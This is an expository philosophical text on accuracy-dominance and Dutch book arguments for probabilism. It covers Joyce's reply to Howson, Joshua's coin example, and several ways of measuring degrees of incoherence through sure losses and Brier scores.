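Howson (2015), in *What probability probably isn't*, objected that the accuracy argument depends on an implausible and unsupported assumption. In his reply, Joyce describes this as the assumption that there is a privileged way of coding truth values, with 1 for truth and 0 for falsehood. The scale for credences is conventional, so measuring their distance from these two numbers may seem arbitrary.

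Joyce (2015), in *The value of truth*, replied that Howson had misunderstood how we measure confidence, and restated the argument so that it doesn't depend on how we code truth and falsehood. A change of scale shows why this should be possible. If we multiply every credence by 9 and add 1, as in Zynda's example, we should code truth as 10 and falsehood as 1. Every gap between a credence and a truth value is then nine times as large, and every Brier score is 81 times as large, so the same credences still dominate the same others.

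Changing the code in this way doesn't remove the difficulty if the scale is uneven. The woman in the earlier example has credences that are the squares of ordinary probabilities, 0.09 in rain and 0.49 in no rain, and she takes square roots before she bets. Certainty is still 1 on her scale and complete disbelief is still 0, so recoding truth changes nothing. Her Brier scores are about 1.07 if it rains and 0.27 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.3 and 0.7 dominate hers, with scores of 0.98 and 0.18.

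If she really is less confident than a coherent person, the accuracy test has found a fault that none of her preferences reveal. If she merely writes 0.09 where others write 0.3, there is no fault, and we should have taken the square roots of her numbers before scoring them. Neither the accuracy test nor betting can show which description is right.

A related objection is that comparisons of accuracy can depend on which quantities are estimated. Suppose the side of a square is 3 metres long. An estimate of 4.5 metres is closer than an estimate of 1 metre. But the corresponding estimates of the area are 20.25 and 1 square metres, and the second is closer to the true area of 9. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2022) applies an argument of this kind, due to David Miller, to credences understood as estimates of truth values. A defender of the accuracy test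 can reply that beliefs are about whether propositions are true, so truth values are the natural quantities. This is plausible, but it adds another assumption to the argument.

### Dominating credences that nobody should adopt

Dominance shows that a better alternative exists, but it may not help a person find one she ought to adopt. Konek discusses an example from Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson and Joyce. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. His Brier score is 0.68 whichever way the coin lands. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.5 either way, so they dominate his.

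But Joshua shouldn't adopt them, because he knows tails is much more likely. He should have credence 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails. These credences score 0.08 if the coin lands tails but 1.28 if it lands heads, so they don't dominate his. Their expected score, weighted by the chances, is 0.32. All the coherent credences that dominate Joshua's give tails between about 0.42 and 0.58, which is far too low given what he knows.

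This criticism therefore compares Joshua with someone whose credences would be unreasonable for him to have, which may seem odd. Joyce replies that the comparison doesn't recommend those credences. In the passage that Konek quotes, Joyce says, "I do not praise Franco when I say that Hitler was worse". Joshua should reconsider his evidence, and the credences he ends up with may not be among those that dominate his present ones.

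This reply is convincing if dominance is only a sign of a fault. If the totals in a set of accounts disagree, we know there is an error even if we don't know which entry to correct. The reply is less convincing if dominance is supposed to be the fault itself. A person who picks a worse option from a menu has made a mistake because she could have picked a better one. Joshua can't reasonably pick any of the coherent alternatives that dominate his credences, so what is wrong with his credences must include their failure to fit his evidence.

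### What undominated credences can still get wrong

Coherent credences are never dominated under the Brier score, so dominance can't reveal any fault that is compatible with the axioms. The woman who knows that a coin is fair but has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails scores 0.18 if it lands heads and 0.98 if it lands tails. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5 either way. They do better on average if we weight the outcomes by the chances (0.5 against 0.58), but worse if the coin lands heads. An accuracy argument for following the chances therefore has the same weakness as Pettigrew's argument from expected losses.

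The accuracy test is better suited to plans for responding to evidence. According to De Bona and Staffel, Briggs and Pettigrew argued in 2020 that if we evaluate present credences and updating plans together, any strategy that violates the axioms or conditionalization is dominated by one that obeys both. The woman who planned to respond to her barometer by lowering her credence in rain to 0.5 would therefore fail an accuracy test as well as a betting test.

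Supporters of the accuracy approach hope to derive all the requirements of rational credence in this way. In 2018 Christopher Meacham objected that their arguments use different principles of choice, some based on dominance and others on expected accuracy, and that these principles might be incompatible.

These tests don't detect conflicts between credences and outright beliefs. The woman who believes that her brother will repay her, although her credence that he will is 0.3, has undominated credences, and so does Fabian. Scoring outright beliefs for accuracy too wouldn't necessarily help, since in the lottery case 1,000 of the 1,001 inconsistent beliefs are true whichever ticket wins.

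### Measuring how incoherent someone is

Both tests have only sorted credences into coherent and incoherent. But credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation seem much less incoherent than credences of 0.99 in each. The size of the sure loss alone can't measure this difference, because a bookmaker can double any loss by doubling the stakes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divided the loss by the amount at risk, and they developed further versions of this idea in *Measures of incoherence* (2002).

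Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails, and prices bets by the credence rule. If a bookmaker sells her a one-dollar bet on each, she is certain to lose 20 cents. We can divide this by several amounts:

| The loss of $0.20 as a share of | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| the total stakes | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| the larger stake | $1.00 | 0.20 |
| the most she could lose on each bet, added up | $1.20 | 0.17 |
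| the most the bookmaker could lose on each bet, added up | $0.80 | 0.25 |

Equal stakes give the highest rate in each row. If one stake is 1.5 times the other, she breaks even when the larger bet wins, so her loss is no longer certain.

Rates based on possible losses can be the same for small and large errors. If someone pays $1.01 for a guaranteed dollar, the most she can lose is one cent, and she is certain to lose it, so her rate is 1. If she pays $1.90, her rate is also 1. As a share of the stake, the losses are 0.01 and 0.90, which seems a much better description of how far wrong she is.

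Rates based on possible losses can still be useful for measuring incoherence in people who state no credences. Schervish and colleagues apply them to a statistician who is testing whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1. She always accepts a 5 per cent chance of rejecting 0 when it is correct, however precise her measurements are. Her preferences among the available tests can be read as bets on whether the quantity is 0, though she would never describe them that way. With precise measurements, she in effect buys a one-dollar bet on 0 for about 72 cents, and with less precise ones she sells the same bet for about 70 cents. Together these preferences cost her about 2.4 cents for every dollar staked.

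Her two tests would be the best choices at credences in 0 of about 0.759 and 0.668, and the most damaging trades use these credences as prices. If *D* is the difference between them, buying at the higher price and selling at the lower costs her *D* for every dollar staked. Her maximum losses on the two bets add up to 1 + *D*, so her highest rate is *D*/(1 + *D*), or about 0.083.

The same formula appears in work on predictive models that revise their forecasts as new data arrive. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, compare a model's present forecast with the average of its possible forecasts after an update, weighted by their probability under the present forecast. If *D* is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event, the largest share of initial wealth that a bookmaker can extract for certain, under a limit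 on liability, is *D*/(1 + *D*).

### One coin and ten coins

Suppose a second woman makes the first woman's mistake about ten coins, with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails for each. If a bookmaker can stake up to a dollar on every bet, he can take 20 cents from her on each coin, or $2 in total. But if his stakes can total only a dollar, he can take no more than 10 cents from either woman. Spreading the dollar over ten coins doesn't increase his profit, because each cent he stakes earns the same amount on any coin.

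Each limit on stakes corresponds to a way of measuring the distance from a person's credences to coherent ones. According to De Bona and Staffel, who credit the result to De Bona and Marcelo Finger, when each stake is limited to one dollar, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change that would make the person's credences coherent. Dragonevskiy's preprint on language models, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), gives a short proof of a companion result, which he treats as already known. If the stakes together may total at most one dollar, the largest sure loss equals the smallest possible value of the largest change to any single credence, among changes that would make the credences coherent.

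Bets priced at coherent credences can't lose in every case, so any sure loss must come from the difference between the person's prices and coherent ones. If the bookmaker can stake up to a dollar on every bet, he can guarantee at most the sum of those differences, or at most the largest difference if he has only a dollar to stake in total. These limits hold for any choice of coherent credences, so the ones nearest the person's own give the tightest limit. Dragonevskiy proved that the bookmaker can always reach it.

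For one coin, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 involves two changes of 0.1, so the largest change is 0.1 and the sum is 0.2. For ten coins, the largest change is still 0.1, but the sum is 2.

The Brier score provides a third measure, the sum of the *squared* changes needed to reach the nearest coherent credences. Dragonevskiy proves that moving to those credences improves the score by at least this amount in every case. No alternative can guarantee a larger improvement, because somebody who already had the nearest coherent credences would expect every alternative to score worse than her own. These are the results for the two women and for a third, who has credence 0.501 in heads and 0.501 in tails for each of a thousand coins:

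| Credences in heads and tails | Sure loss, total stakes at most $1 | Sure loss, each stake at most $1 | Guaranteed improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6, one coin | $0.10 | $0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.6, ten coins | $0.10 | $2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.501 and 0.501, a thousand coins | $0.001 | $2.00 | 0.002 |

Under the limit on total stakes, a person's sure loss doesn't reflect how many mistakes she makes. Suppose the woman with ten coins corrects her credences about nine of them, but her two credences about the tenth rise to 0.61 each. Her sure loss rises from 10 cents to 11, although she has removed nearly all her incoherence. If the limit is instead a dollar on each bet, her sure loss falls from $2 to 22 cents.

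Julia Staffel prefers the limit on each stake, which seems right if we want to know how incoherent a person's credences are overall. But this measure has a flaw too, since it treats ten substantial mistakes as equal to a thousand tiny ones. The limit on total stakes is better for finding the worst mistake. The Brier measure reflects both the number and size of mistakes, though the weight it gives to large ones depends on the choice to use squares.

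### Further faults in people who are already incoherent

Measuring degrees of incoherence can reveal faults that a yes-or-no test cannot, even one that classifies everyone correctly. Once a person is bookable, further faults don't change the result of a yes-or-no test.

De Bona and Staffel give the example of Jane and Clara, who have the same credences: 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in its negation. These are incoherent, because the first two should sum to the third. If they learn B, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A, and Clara plans to have credence 0.3. Their present credences alone expose both women to a Dutch book, and both plan to be coherent after learning B, but Jane's plan fits her present credences much better.

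The standard rule of conditionalization assumes coherent starting credences, so it doesn't apply to either woman. De Bona and Staffel propose that a plan shouldn't increase the sure loss a person is already open to. The smallest total change that makes the women's credences coherent is 0.1, which they could add to either of the first two credences or divide between them. The resulting credence in A given B would be between 4/9 and 5/9, or about 0.44 and 0.56. Jane's plan is within this range and Clara's isn't.

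### Smaller losses and worse decisions

It is tempting to treat a smaller possible sure loss as a sign of better guidance for action. Konek argues against this with Joshua, whose credences of 0.2 and 0.2 guarantee a loss of 30 cents if the stakes total a dollar. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would remove the loss and improve his accuracy whichever way the coin landed. But suppose he has to choose between these options, with heads having a chance of 0.2:

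| | Heads | Tails | Expected value by the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, and gives tails the remaining weight of 0.8, he chooses G, the better option. After he moves to a credence of 0.5 in each, he values F at 3.5 and G at 2.5, so he chooses F. If he decides by his credence in tails instead, he chooses F both before and after the move. Counting both credences, he becomes a worse decision-maker by making this move, while moving to 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails would lead him to choose G whichever credence he used.

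This example depends on how Joshua uses his credences. The expected-utility rule, applied to his original weights of 0.2 and 0.2, gives F a value of 1.4 and G a value of 1, so he chooses F both before and after the move. Konek's more general point doesn't depend on any such rule. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster's credences are far better guides to action.

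Konek suggests measuring practical value with strictly proper scores, for reasons given by Schervish, Levinstein and Pettigrew. Konek also shows that if the scores for practical value and accuracy are similar enough, an incoherent person can always move towards coherence in a way guaranteed to improve both. For Joshua, that guarantee still doesn't single out 0.2 and 0.8, the credences his evidence supports.
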